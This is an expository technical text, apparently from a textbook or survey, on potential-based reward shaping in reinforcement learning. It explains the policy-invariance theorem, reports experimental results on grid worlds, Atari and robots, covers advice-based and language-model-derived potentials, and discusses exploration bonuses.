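When γ = 1, the factor γᴺ never shrinks, so a bounded potential is not enough. The theorem then requires an end state that the agent can never leave and that gives no further reward, and every policy must reach it with probability 1. A potential of zero there again gives Q′* = Q* − Φ. Grześ shows that without discounting, any other potential also works if all the goals share it, because it adds the same amount to every run that finishes. This is why a penalty of 3 for each backward move worked in the previous section. That scheme amounts to potentials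 of 0, 3, 6 and 9, with another 9 at the goal. With discounting, a shared potential C adds γᴺC, which depends on how long the agent took to finish.

The 1999 theorem assumes that Φ stays fixed during training. Devlin and Kudenko extended it in 2012 to potentials that change over time.

### The 1999 experiments

Ng and colleagues tested the method on a square grid, which Klassen describes in detail. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite one, with a reward of −1 per step and no discounting. It chooses one of four directions and moves that way with probability 0.8. Otherwise it moves in a random direction. Because of these random moves, every policy eventually reaches the goal, as the theorem requires when γ = 1.

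A good potential should estimate how much reward is still to come, which here is minus the number of steps left. The random moves cancel out on average, so an agent that heads for the goal gets about 0.8 cells closer per step. Ng and colleagues therefore used

Φ₀(s) = −(Manhattan distance to the goal) / 0.8

where the Manhattan distance counts cells along rows and columns. They compared an agent without shaping, an agent with this potential and an agent with half of it. Halving the potential tests a guess that ranks the states correctly but gets the scale wrong.

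The effect on a single step is easy to calculate. Away from the walls, trying to move towards the goal earns shaping of 0.8/0.8 = 1 on average, and trying to move away earns −1. Adding the step cost gives the following averages:

| Potential | Move towards the goal | Move away from it |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 |
| ½Φ₀ | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Φ₀ | 0 | −2 |

Without shaping, the immediate reward is the same for a good move and a bad one, so the agent cannot tell them apart until information has propagated back from the goal. With either potential, the immediate reward distinguishes them. Ng and colleagues concluded that such potentials can substantially reduce learning time.

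In a second version of the grid, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The state included a record of the flags it had already picked up. There are five stages, counting the goal, and the potential assumes that they take about equally long and that the agent is halfway through the current one:

Φ₀(s) = −t · (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

Here n is the number of stages completed and t is an estimate of the number of steps needed. If t is fixed, the potential rises by t/5 with each flag and stays the same in between. The agent then earns rewards for subgoals, as the soccer robot did for touching the ball, but it cannot collect the same flag twice. Ng and colleagues also tried a more finely tuned estimate, Φ₁.

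The experiments used small worlds that the designers knew well enough to estimate the number of remaining steps closely. They show that a well-informed potential can speed up learning, but provide little evidence about tasks where nobody can make such an estimate. The guarantee about the best policy comes from the proof and doesn't depend on these experiments.

### The ideal potential

In the table above, the full potential brought the average reward for a good move to zero. The best possible potential is the optimal value function of the original task, Φ = V*, which makes this average exactly zero in every state. Shaping subtracts the potential from the value, so the optimal value in the shaped process is V* − V* = 0 in every state.

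In the four-state example with γ = 0.9, the optimal values are 70.19, 79.1, 89 and 100. If we use these as potentials, each step on the direct path has a total reward of 0, including the step into the goal, where the 100 from the task cancels the 100 of lost potential. Stepping back from the second state to the first earns −1 + 0.9 × 70.19 − 79.1, or about −16.9. The agent no longer has to plan ahead, because the immediate reward for each move already includes all its later consequences. Parr notes that value iteration, which computes values by repeatedly applying the Bellman equation, would converge in one pass if it started from zero.

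The difficulty is that V* is what the agent is trying to learn. A designer who had V*, and knew where each action leads, could pick the best action in every state without training. Starting a Q-learning agent's estimates at V* has the same problem. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* showed that this is closely related to shaping with V*.

Designers therefore have to use an approximation based on something they can measure without solving the task, such as the distance to the goal or the number of flags collected. For a cart balancing a pole, Parr suggests using the negative of the pole's angle from upright as the potential. An agent that would otherwise be penalised only for crashing then gets a negative shaping reward as soon as the pole starts to tip.

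## What potential-based shaping does to learning speed and behaviour

Policy invariance guarantees that shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal, but not how quickly an agent learns one or how it behaves while learning. An agent with limited training time can therefore fail a task even though the best policy for its shaped reward is correct. Potential-based shaping has sped up learning in some tasks and slowed or prevented it in others.

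### The potential as a starting estimate

Wiewiora compared two Q-learning agents. One starts with estimates Q(s, a) and receives shaping rewards. The other receives no shaping, but its starting estimates are higher by the potential: Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Φ(s). Suppose both take action a in state s, get the task reward r and arrive in s′. Each then moves its estimate by the learning rate times an error:

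Shaped agent: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Agent with raised estimates: r + γ · max over a′ of Q′(s′, a′) − Q′(s, a)

Substituting Q + Φ for Q′ in the second line turns it into the first. Both agents therefore change their estimates by the same amount. The gap between the estimates is still Φ(s), so the same argument applies to every later step.

In the four-state example with γ = 0.9 and potentials of −9, −6, −3 and 0, suppose the shaped agent starts with every estimate at zero. Its first step forward has a task reward of −1 and a shaping reward of 3.6, so the error is 2.6. The unshaped agent starts with estimates of −9 in the first state and −6 in the second. Its target for the same step is −1 + 0.9 × (−6) = −6.4, so its error is −6.4 − (−9) = 2.6 as well.

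In any state, the two agents' estimates differ by the same amount for every action, so the agents behave identically under any rule that depends only on the differences between estimates. Greedy, ε-greedy and softmax selection are all such rules. Softmax makes an action's probability proportional to the exponential of its estimate. Making the probability proportional to the estimate itself would break the equivalence. Estimates of 1 and 2 would give the better action a probability of 67%, but raising both by 10 would reduce this to 52%. Bahrpeyma also warns against extending the result to neural networks without qualification, since changing one of a network's estimates changes others too.

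A designer could therefore give a table-based agent all the benefits of shaping by setting its initial values before training, and Wiewiora recommends doing so when the states are discrete. Shaping also carries the same risks as poorly chosen initial values. If the estimates start below their optimal values, the agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal. In a deterministic task, it needs only polynomial time if the estimates start high enough, because each action that returns less than expected makes the untried ones look better.

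### Progress and the per-step term

An agent that judged actions only by the complete return of each run would gain nothing from shaping, because the shaping rewards add the same total to every run from a given state. Any gain in speed has to come from learning from single steps or short stretches, where the shaping rewards have not yet cancelled. It therefore helps to split the reward for one step in two:

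γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets measures progress. Khabibullaev and Dandekar call the other part the per-step term, and the agent receives it even when it stands still. Since γ − 1 is negative, this term is a small penalty on every step when the potential is positive, and a small reward when the potential is negative.

The per-step term can outweigh the progress. At γ = 0.9, an agent at a potential of 9 gets a negative shaping reward for any increase in potential smaller than 1. At a potential of −9, it gets a positive shaping reward for any decrease smaller than 1. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that continuous potentials always produce some errors of this kind.

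They also ask when the first update makes an action look better than the untried ones. If every estimate starts at Q₀ and the first reward, including shaping, is R′, the target is R′ + γQ₀. The estimate rises only if

R′ > (1 − γ)Q₀

A good potential can fail this test because of the task reward or the starting estimates. Müller and Kudenko first used the ideal potential, V*, on a 25 × 25 grid, where the best actions have a total reward of exactly zero and all others have less. Agents learned quickly when their estimates started at zero, but did not converge within 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. If the estimates start at 1, even the best action returns less than the agent expects, so it has to try every action, possibly several times. If they start at −1, a poor action can return more than the agent expects, and the agent then repeats it.

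Their remedy is to add a constant c to the potential of every non-terminal state. This adds (γ − 1)c to each ordinary step without changing the progress part. The designer can choose c to cancel both the usual step reward and the effect of the starting estimates. In further grid experiments with a reward only at the goal, they tried several shifts for each of three starting estimates. For each estimate, only the matching shift produced the optimal policy within 250,000 steps.

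The shift has a drawback on the last step, because terminal potentials must stay at zero. With a reward of −1 per step, estimates starting at zero and γ = 0.95, the matching shift is c = −20. Every ordinary step then gains 1, but ending the episode anywhere gains 20. In the version of the grid with this step reward, some agents learned almost at once, while others kept returning to a place where the time limit had ended an earlier episode. Müller and Kudenko did not see this problem when they trained DQN on Mountain Car, where the matching shift gave the best results. In that task, a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and the agent loses 1 per step.

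### Why stepping into lava earns a reward

Khabibullaev and Dandekar studied an agent crossing a 9 × 9 grid in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. In LavaCrossing, a line of lava with one opening separates the start from the goal, and stepping into the lava ends the episode with no task reward. The potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by the starting distance, so it rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal.

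Lava is a terminal state too, so its potential must also be 0. An agent that steps into it from state s therefore receives

γ × 0 − Φ(s) = −Φ(s)

which is positive. With straight-line distance, stepping into lava halfway to the goal earns 0.5, while the best possible step towards the goal earns about 0.12. By dying, the agent collects in one go the shaping it would otherwise have earned over the rest of the route.

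The best policy still avoids the lava. The discounted shaping rewards from the start of an episode add up to 1 whether it ends in lava or at the goal, so only the task reward separates the two outcomes. But an agent that has never reached the goal has seen no task reward, and stepping into lava gives it a larger immediate reward than it has ever had from moving forward. Adding 1 to the non-terminal potentials would turn the shaping reward for stepping into lava into a penalty, but it would also penalise the step into the goal.

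### The crossing experiments

Khabibullaev and Dandekar ran 160 training runs with PPO and fixed the conditions and statistical tests of their main experiments in advance. Besides LavaCrossing, they used SimpleCrossing, which has a wall in place of the lava. The map changed every episode. The agent had no memory and saw only the 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells around it. It had 324 steps to reach the goal and earned a reward between 0.1 and 1 for doing so, with more for a faster crossing.

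They compared two potentials, one based on straight-line distance and one on the length of the shortest path around walls and lava. Both used the full map, which the agent could not see. Each condition had ten runs of 3 million steps. The main measure was the average success rate over training, calculated as the area under the curve (AUC) of success rate against training time and scaled from 0 to 1.

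| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaCrossing, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| LavaCrossing, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| SimpleCrossing, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| SimpleCrossing, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

On LavaCrossing, the shortest-path potential beat both the straight-line potential and no shaping by 0.27 to 0.39, with either view size. The smallest gain, over no shaping with the larger view, was barely statistically significant (p = 0.0499 after correction for multiple comparisons). The straight-line potential was no better than no shaping, and on SimpleCrossing with the smaller view it was reliably worse, by 0.12.

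The unshaped agents' failures explain much of this. With the larger view, they often died in the first 50,000 steps, but after about 100,000 steps they mostly failed by running out of time. In 88% of those episodes they never crossed the lava line, so their problem was finding the opening. The shortest path to the goal runs through the opening, while the straight line often runs into the lava. After training with the larger view, agents with the straight-line potential ran out of time before crossing in 23% of episodes, compared with 6% for agents with the shortest-path potential.

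Shaping also led to more deaths in lava early in training, as the calculation for lava predicts. Over the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, the share of episodes ending in lava was 0.225 without shaping, 0.289 with the shortest-path potential and 0.533 with the straight-line potential. With the smaller view, the shares were 0.187, 0.430 and 0.582. This comparison was exploratory, but the differences are large. These deaths only waste time in a simulator, but similar failures might destroy a physical robot.

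Khabibullaev and Dandekar subtracted 0.118 from the straight-line potential of cells next to the lava, but neither the AUC nor the death rate improved. This penalty is a poor deterrent because the agent loses 0.118 on moving next to the lava but gets it back on stepping in, when the shaping reward is −Φ(s). The penalty can also discourage the only safe route, because the cells on either side of the opening border the lava in many positions.

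The 20 runs with the improvement bonus were split between these two tasks, and none learned. Most agents did learn with the straight-line potential, which contained the same information about distance as the bonus, so the difference came from the form of the reward.

### Runs that never learned

On SimpleCrossing with the smaller view, the shortest-path potential had a low average because three of the ten runs never learned the task. Their agents went in loops until time ran out. The other seven runs ended with success rates of at least 94%. All ten runs without shaping learned the task.

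Khabibullaev and Dandekar first suspected the per-step term. Their potentials are negative, so an agent that turns on the spot receives a small reward on every step. Without discounting, these rewards can total about 3.24 in an episode spent at the starting distance, compared with about 0.1 in a successful episode of 20 steps. In the failed runs, agents collected more total reward by running out of time than by reaching the goal. Discounting nearly removes the difference, but PPO learns from short stretches of experience and, in this set-up, from rewards rescaled during training.

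To test this explanation, they added 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state, which turned the per-step reward into a penalty. Two of ten new runs still never learned, and looping was no less common. So the per-step reward cannot be the whole explanation, and the cause is still unknown.

One remaining possible cause is the critic, a second network that PPO trains to estimate the value function V. PPO evaluates actions using errors of the form r + γV(s′) − V(s). With shaping, the critic should learn V − Φ, and if it learns this exactly, the potential cancels and the errors are the same as without shaping. But Φ depends on the agent's position on the map, which the critic often cannot infer from a 5 × 5 view. Reward rescaling is another possible cause, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested neither.

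### Using the agent's own estimate

A potential based on the shortest path requires a map. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, avoid the need for outside knowledge by using the agent's current estimate of each state's value as the potential:

Φ(s) = η · max over a of Q(s, a)

Here η scales the potential, which changes as the agent learns. One can prove that no fixed potential would produce the same updates, so this shaping is not equivalent to changing the starting values. For η between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), the estimates still converge to Q* minus a multiple of V*, which leaves the best action in each state unchanged.

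They tested the method with DQN on 40 Atari games. It improved the score by more than 10% in 21 games and lowered it in 6. These results are somewhat inflated, because for each game they chose the best of six nonzero scales after seeing the scores, with five runs per scale. The proof does not cover the experiments. At γ = 0.99 it holds only for η up to about 0.005, while the best overall results came at around η = 2, about 400 times higher.

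It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from better guidance. Adamczyk and colleagues show that, for a simpler learner that estimates only the values of states, their method is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the task reward by the same number. At η = 2, the learning rate triples and the task reward shrinks to a third. DQN is more complicated, but part of its improvement could come from a similar rescaling.

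### A running robot

Shaping can be useful even when it barely speeds up learning. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, used PPO to train a simulated humanoid robot to run at commanded speeds. They started with a basic reward for following the commands smoothly and efficiently, then added rewards for an upright body, a height of 0.6 metres and symmetrical, straight legs. One group of agents received these extra rewards directly on every step, while another received them in potential-based form, as rewards for improvement.

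Over ten runs of each kind, the potential-based agents learned only slightly faster than the others and scored slightly higher on the basic reward. Their results were more consistent, with a variance between runs of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 for no shaping. They had the clearest advantage when Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each added reward from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Direct rewards with large weights led agents to neglect the running task, whereas the potential-based agents performed well across most of the range. At the tuned weights, the robot ran at an average height of 0.596 metres with direct shaping and 0.639 metres with potential-based shaping.

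These agents lacked the full guarantee because Jeon and colleagues left out the discount factor after finding training unstable with the correct formula. Leaving it out adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to each shaping reward. Since PPO used γ = 0.99, the agents in effect received potential-based shaping plus a direct reward scaled by 0.01. A direct reward that small can do little to distort the task, which fits their finding that the weights mattered less.

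### When shaping helps

Even the ideal potential can make little difference. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) applied PPO to a trading game with a known solution and used the exact optimal values as the potential. The average shaped reward for an action then depended directly on how far it was from the best action. In five pairs of runs with matching starting networks and market data, shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14. Shaping also made the reward on each step about 75% more variable. The experiment found no reliable benefit, though five pairs are too few to rule out a modest one.

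Shaping helps more when an agent would otherwise spend its time exploring the wrong states. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) analyses an agent that has a rough estimate of every state's optimal value and knows how far too low the estimate can be, so it can calculate an upper limit on each state's value. If the upper limit on an action's value is clearly below what the agent could get by acting differently, the agent soon stops taking that action and stops visiting states it could reach only through such actions. The main term in the paper's bound on the agent's losses during learning then grows with the number of remaining states, which can be far smaller than the total.

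In the simulations, the gain was large when the agent started in the middle of a long corridor with the goal at one end, because the estimates ruled out the other half. The gain was much smaller when the agent started at one end and could go only one way. The algorithm uses the estimates to cap learned values and scale exploration bonuses, and does not use the potential formula. The result therefore explains why knowledge about the task can save so much time, but does not show that potential-based rewards are the best way to supply it.

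The crossing experiments fit this account. Shaping added little on SimpleCrossing, where unshaped agents already succeeded nearly every time. On LavaCrossing the difficulty was finding the opening, and only the potential that rose along a path through it helped. The evidence so far favours potential-based shaping when exploration is the bottleneck and the potential rises along a route the agent can travel. The 1999 grid experiments met both conditions. An untrained agent had to find a distant goal by trial and error, and because there were no walls, the Manhattan distance equalled the length of the shortest path.

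## Advice, changing potentials and learned rewards

A potential over states rewards the agent for being in good states, but designers often know more about which actions are good. When a pole leans to the right, for example, the cart under it should move right. Researchers have extended potential-based shaping to cover advice about actions, potentials that change during training and potentials learned from other models. Some of these extensions kept the guarantee of policy invariance, but others lost it, and nobody noticed for years.

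### Advice about actions

In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan let the potential depend on the action as well as the state. They called this advice and proposed two ways to turn it into a reward. Look-ahead advice uses the agent's next action, a′:

F(s, a, s′, a′) = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

The terms cancel along a run as they do for ordinary potentials, but they leave −Φ(s, a), which depends on the first action. Shaping therefore no longer changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount.

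This matters when the agent chooses an action. In the four-state example with γ = 0.9, stepping forward from the second state is worth 79.1 and stepping back 62.2. Suppose the designer recommends forward moves by giving them a potential of 20 and backward moves a potential of 0. The shaped values are then 59.1 for forward and 62.2 for back. An agent that had learned these values perfectly and chose the higher one would step back, against the designer's advice. To correct for this, the agent has to add the potential back and take the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a). Early in training, when the estimates are all zero, this rule selects the advised action. Later, the estimates include the effect of the shaping rewards, which cancels the added potential, so the advice no longer affects the choice.

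Look-back advice uses the previous state and action instead:

F = Φ(sₜ, aₜ) − Φ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) / γ

The discounted sum of the shaping rewards from the choice of aₜ onward is −Φ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)/γ. The current choice cannot affect that amount, so the agent can simply take the action with the highest estimated value. However, the reward now depends on how the agent reached its current state, information the state may not include. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that the 2003 work gave a theoretical framework only for look-ahead advice.

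### Potentials that change during training

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, allowed the potential to change while the agent learns. Their formula adds a time to each potential:

F(s, t, s′, t′) = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t and t′ are the times when the agent arrived in s and s′. The discounted sum over a run still telescopes to −Φ(s₀, t₀), because every potential after the first appears twice, with the same time and opposite signs. The potential of a state can change in any way between visits. The program only has to store the value it used when the agent arrived and subtract it when the agent leaves. If it recalculates the potential in between, the terms no longer cancel.

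Laud had argued that the potential must converge before the agent can. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. Each time the agent entered a state, they gave that state a new random potential between 0 and 50. In another version, the potential was a random number between 0 and the state's distance to the goal, which tended to reward moving away from the goal. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes each, the agents took longer to learn with either potential than without shaping, but they still learned the 41-step route.

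They also tested a game in which two players earn 10 if they coordinate and lose 10 if they fail to, or can take a safe 5. Without shaping, the players learned to earn the 10 less than 10% of the time. Random potentials made that outcome more common by changing how the players explored. The players never settled on the losing outcome, which is not a Nash equilibrium.

These potentials never settled, but their averages stayed the same. In the first version of the maze, every state had an average potential of 25, so with no discounting the average shaping reward was zero. A learning rate of 0.05 could smooth out the remaining noise. A potential that drifts in one direction is harder to handle, because the agent's table mixes estimates learned at different times. Suppose the agent learned the value of going left when a state's potential was 0, and the value of going right after the potential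 had risen to 10. If the two actions are equally good, its estimate for going right will be 10 lower than its estimate for going left. More practice with both actions corrects the error, but it may remain if the agent has stopped trying one of them.

The equivalence between shaping and starting estimates also breaks down, because no starting estimate can reflect later changes in the potential.

### Turning any reward into a potential

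Potentials over actions can lose part of the advice. Harutyunyan and colleagues give the example of an expert who recommends the same action in two states and assigns it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from one state to the other, the agent receives a shaping reward of 1 − 1 = 0 for following the advice, ignoring discounting. The expert would rather specify the reward directly, as a function R†(s, a), while keeping policy invariance.

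Their solution was to learn a second value function alongside the main one and use it as the potential. This function, Φ, learns from the advice with its sign reversed. Once it has settled, it satisfies

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γ · E[Φ(s′, a′)]

Rearranging gives γ · E[Φ(s′, a′)] − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a). On average, the look-ahead formula therefore gives the agent exactly the reward the expert wanted. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that this shaping also left the best policy unchanged. By their calculation, the shaped values differed from the true ones by Φ₀(s, a), the potential before training, so no correction would be needed if Φ started at zero.

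The new method sped up learning on the 20 × 20 grid where a direct bonus for moving right or down had trapped agents in loops. On the pole-balancing task, it learned reliably within about 30 episodes and beat both direct advice and a potential based on the pole's angle.

Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (*Policy Transfer using Reward Shaping*, 2015) used the method to transfer a policy from an easier task to a harder one, using the old policy as the advice. The transfer sped up learning on a harder version of Mountain Car even when the old policy had trained for only 25 episodes, about half as many as it needed to converge. They repeated the claim that the shaping preserved the order of all policies.

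*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) found the mistake. If the agent takes action a in state s at time t, the shaping rewards from then on add up to −Φₜ(s, a), where Φₜ is the potential at time t. The earlier calculation started at time 0, so its result was right only for the first action the agent ever took. Starting Φ at zero does not help, because Φ changes as soon as learning begins.

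The error is also visible without the algebra. If the shaping reward equals R† on average, the agent in effect maximises the task reward plus R†. This is equivalent to adding R† directly as a bonus, which potential-based shaping was designed to avoid.

Behboudian and colleagues tested the 2015 method with bad advice on a 2 × 2 grid. The goal was worth 1, the discount factor was 0.3, and the advice gave 1 for each move away from the goal. If an agent next to the goal receives this advice as a direct reward, stepping away and back forever is worth 1 + 0.3² + 0.3⁴ + …, or about 1.10, which is more than the 1 for entering the goal. Agents trained with the method did not converge to the best policy, even with more exploration. Harutyunyan and colleagues had tested only sensible advice, which could not reveal this failure.

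The correction is to choose the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φₜ(s, a). With this rule, the agents found the best policy despite the bad advice, but good advice now made them learn more slowly than agents with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues attribute this to a change in the potential during learning. Positive advice lowers Φ over time, so the latest value, which the agent uses to choose actions, is lower than the values that shaped its earlier rewards. The correction then makes the agent less likely to choose the recommended actions.

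They proposed leaving the reward alone. In their method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), the agent learns Q from the task reward and Φ from the reversed advice, then takes the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls to 0 over a set number of episodes. After that the advice has no influence, and the agent is an ordinary learner on the original task. PIES beat learning without advice on both the 20 × 20 grid and the pole-balancing task.

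The method's guarantee depends on switching the advice off, and the designer has to decide when. On the 2 × 2 grid, Behboudian and colleagues set the schedule to 50 episodes for good advice and 5 for bad advice. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't set the schedule that way.

### Rewards suited to a limited agent

Preserving the best policy is a sensible aim if the agent can find and carry out that policy. In 2009, Singh, Lewis and Barto posed a different problem, which they called the optimal reward problem. Given a particular agent, which reward function should it train on to produce the most true reward? Sorg, Singh and Lewis developed the idea in 2010 for agents with limited ability to plan or learn. In symbols, the designer looks for

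R̂* = argmax over R̂ in 𝓡 of E[G_true(agent trained on R̂)]

where 𝓡 is the set of reward functions under consideration and G_true is the return under the true reward. For an agent that always finds and follows an optimal policy, the true reward is already a solution. A limited agent may do better with a different one.

Suppose a Q-learning agent takes a random action 10% of the time, even after training. A short path to its goal is worth 10 but passes three cells beside a cliff, and falling gives a reward of −100. A long, safe path is worth 8. One of the four possible actions leads over the edge, so the agent has a 2.5% chance of falling at each of the three cells, or about 7.3% overall. Q-learning's estimates leave out this risk because they assume that the agent will take the best action at every later step. The agent therefore prefers the short path, which averages only about 0.927 ×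 10 − 0.073 × 100, or 2. If the designer subtracts 1 for each cell beside the cliff, the short path appears to be worth 7, so the agent takes the long path and earns 8.

Potential-based shaping could not have produced this improvement, because it preserves the ranking that misled the agent. But the penalty suits only this agent. If the designer later turns off the random actions, the short path becomes the better one, and the agent loses 2 points per run because of the penalty.

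In one of Singh, Lewis and Barto's experiments, an agent had to find food and water in a grid. Its score counted only the time it spent not hungry, but it could not eat while thirsty. The best reward function they found depended on thirst as well as hunger.

Bahrpeyma groups the 2010 work with later methods that adjust rewards according to measured task performance. These methods need a reliable measure of true reward and may have to train a new agent for every candidate reward.

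### Potentials and rewards written by models

Language models can now supply the advice. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, trained simulated robot arms to open windows, press buttons and operate kitchen appliances. A vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text, received a description of the goal and two images from the robot's experience. It judged which image was closer to the goal. A smaller network learned a score r(s) from these comparisons, and the potential was

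Φ(s) = 0.9 · sigmoid(r(s))

The sigmoid function keeps the potential between 0 and 0.9, below the goal reward of 1. Terminal states have a potential of 0. As the network improved, Müller and Kudenko recalculated the shaping rewards for all stored experience, so the agent did not learn from outdated potentials.

They compared this with adding the learned score directly to the task reward. In five main tasks, with five runs each, agents using the potential-based version always learned faster than agents with only the task reward. Agents using the direct version did about as well on two tasks, but on the other three the added score interfered with learning, and they could settle on poor policies. In the button-pressing task, the potential-based agents beat agents trained on a reward that people had designed using information the model did not have.

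The models were small and often wrong. On test images from the five tasks, they agreed with the correct ranking 55% to 75% of the time, compared with 49.5% for always choosing the same position. On two further tasks, their judgements were no better than chance, but the potential-based agents still did slightly better than those without shaping.

To study the effect of errors, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. Potentials trained on mostly wrong answers slowed the agents at first, yet even agents whose labels were all wrong eventually outperformed those with no shaping. Policy invariance explains why wrong labels need not ruin the final policy, but it doesn't explain why they would help. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the shaping made exploration more efficient even when it was misleading. If so, some of the gain from accurate labels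 may also depend little on their accuracy.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had a language model write reward functions as code, without requiring them to follow the potential form. One function gave 0.02 for every forward step in DoorKey, a grid world where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Fifty steps earned as much as the largest reward for finishing. The agent walked in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time.

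Wang and colleagues also tried revising the rewards. After a short training run, the language model received its own code, the results and a description of likely faults, then wrote a new version, up to three times. This amounts to a small search for a good reward, judged partly by how often the trained agent succeeds. The average success rates over ten runs were:

| Task | No added reward | Written once | Revised | Written by people |
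|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Added rewards helped most when the task had clear intermediate steps, such as picking up a key. On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did better without them. Much of the revised rewards' advantage came from better instructions. When Wang and colleagues gave the model the same warnings and description of the program from the start, the benefit of revision varied between tasks and models. None of the six comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

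Reward hacking was also hard to detect automatically. A detection rule raised an alarm when the average shaped reward was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20%. In a small test with three runs per condition, removing this rule raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%, probably because the alarm had led the language model to rewrite rewards that were working.

Writing the reward as a difference of potentials is not enough if the details are wrong. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, propose that a language model divide a task into subgoals and score the agent's progress towards the current one, g. The shaping reward is

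F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

They present a proof of policy invariance, but the sum does not telescope when the subgoal changes. On arriving in s′, the agent receives γΦ(s′, g) for the old subgoal. On its next step, it loses Φ(s′, g′) for the new one. Discounted to the step when the subgoal changed, this leaves

γ[Φ(s′, g) − Φ(s′, g′)]

If the agent has just completed the old subgoal and barely started the new one, the difference is close to the largest possible potential. The formula therefore adds a bonus for each completed subgoal. If the agent could get the planner to set the same subgoal again, it could collect the bonus repeatedly.

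Hounwanou and colleagues checked their result on a three-state example with potentials for states only, which could not reveal this problem. They also ran a pilot in a grid world, but turned shaping off because it would have needed about two language model calls per step.

Using Φ(s′, g′) in the first term makes the sum telescope again, provided the agent's state includes the current subgoal and whatever else determines the next one. Completing a subgoal would then bring a penalty, because progress on the new subgoal starts near zero. The designer can avoid this by including the number of completed subgoals in the potential, as Ng and colleagues did for the flags in their 1999 grid.

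## Exploration bonuses from visit counts and prediction errors

An exploration bonus rewards the agent for whatever is unfamiliar. It requires only the agent's own experience, whereas shaping requires knowledge, from a person or a model, of which states or actions are good. Whether the bonus does harm depends largely on whether it fades once the agent has learned what it needs.

### Optimism about the unknown

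As with starting estimates, overestimating an untried action is safer than underestimating it, because an agent that overestimates the action will try it and correct the error, but one that underestimates it may never find out. This is the argument for "optimism in the face of uncertainty", the rule of treating unfamiliar actions as if they were good.

Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, describes an agent called Dyna-Q+ that learns a model of its environment and practises on ten simulated steps for every real one. It adds a bonus of κ√t to the reward for an action, where κ is a small constant and t is the number of steps since the agent last tried that action in that state.

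Sutton tested the agent in mazes that changed during training. When a barrier closed the short route after 1,000 steps, the agent found the longer one with or without the bonus. When a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps, only the agent with the bonus found it. The old route still worked, so the other agents kept using it. But the bonus for an action grows for as long as the agent doesn't try it, so the agent keeps returning to actions it has already estimated to be poor. Sutton notes that in a world that never changes, Dyna-Q+, the agent with the bonus, eventually does worse than the same agent without it.

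*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) gave optimism a formal justification. The agent starts with a model in which every action earns the largest possible reward and leads to an imaginary state where that reward continues forever. Once the agent has tried an action in a state a set number of times, it replaces those assumptions for that action and state with what it observed. The agent always follows the best policy for its current model.

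If that policy keeps to familiar actions, the model is accurate about them, and the agent earns roughly what the model predicts. No other policy can do much better, because this one has the highest predicted reward even though the model overestimates the value of everything unfamiliar. If the policy is likely to reach an unfamiliar action, the agent is likely to learn about that action. This can happen only a limited number of times because the number of state-action pairs is finite. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that the agent comes close to the best average reward in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions.

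The agent must know the largest possible reward in advance, and the proof requires a very large number of tries. With 100 states, rewards of up to 1, an error of 0.1 and an optimal policy whose average reward settles within 50 steps, the formula gives about 8 × 10¹⁵ tries of each action in each state.

### A bonus that shrinks with the count

R-max treats an action as completely unknown until the last required try and as completely known afterwards. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, analysed a gradual version. Their agent chooses the action with the highest Q̃(s, a), where

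Q̃(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ · Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) · max over a′ of Q̃(s′, a′) + β/√n(s, a)

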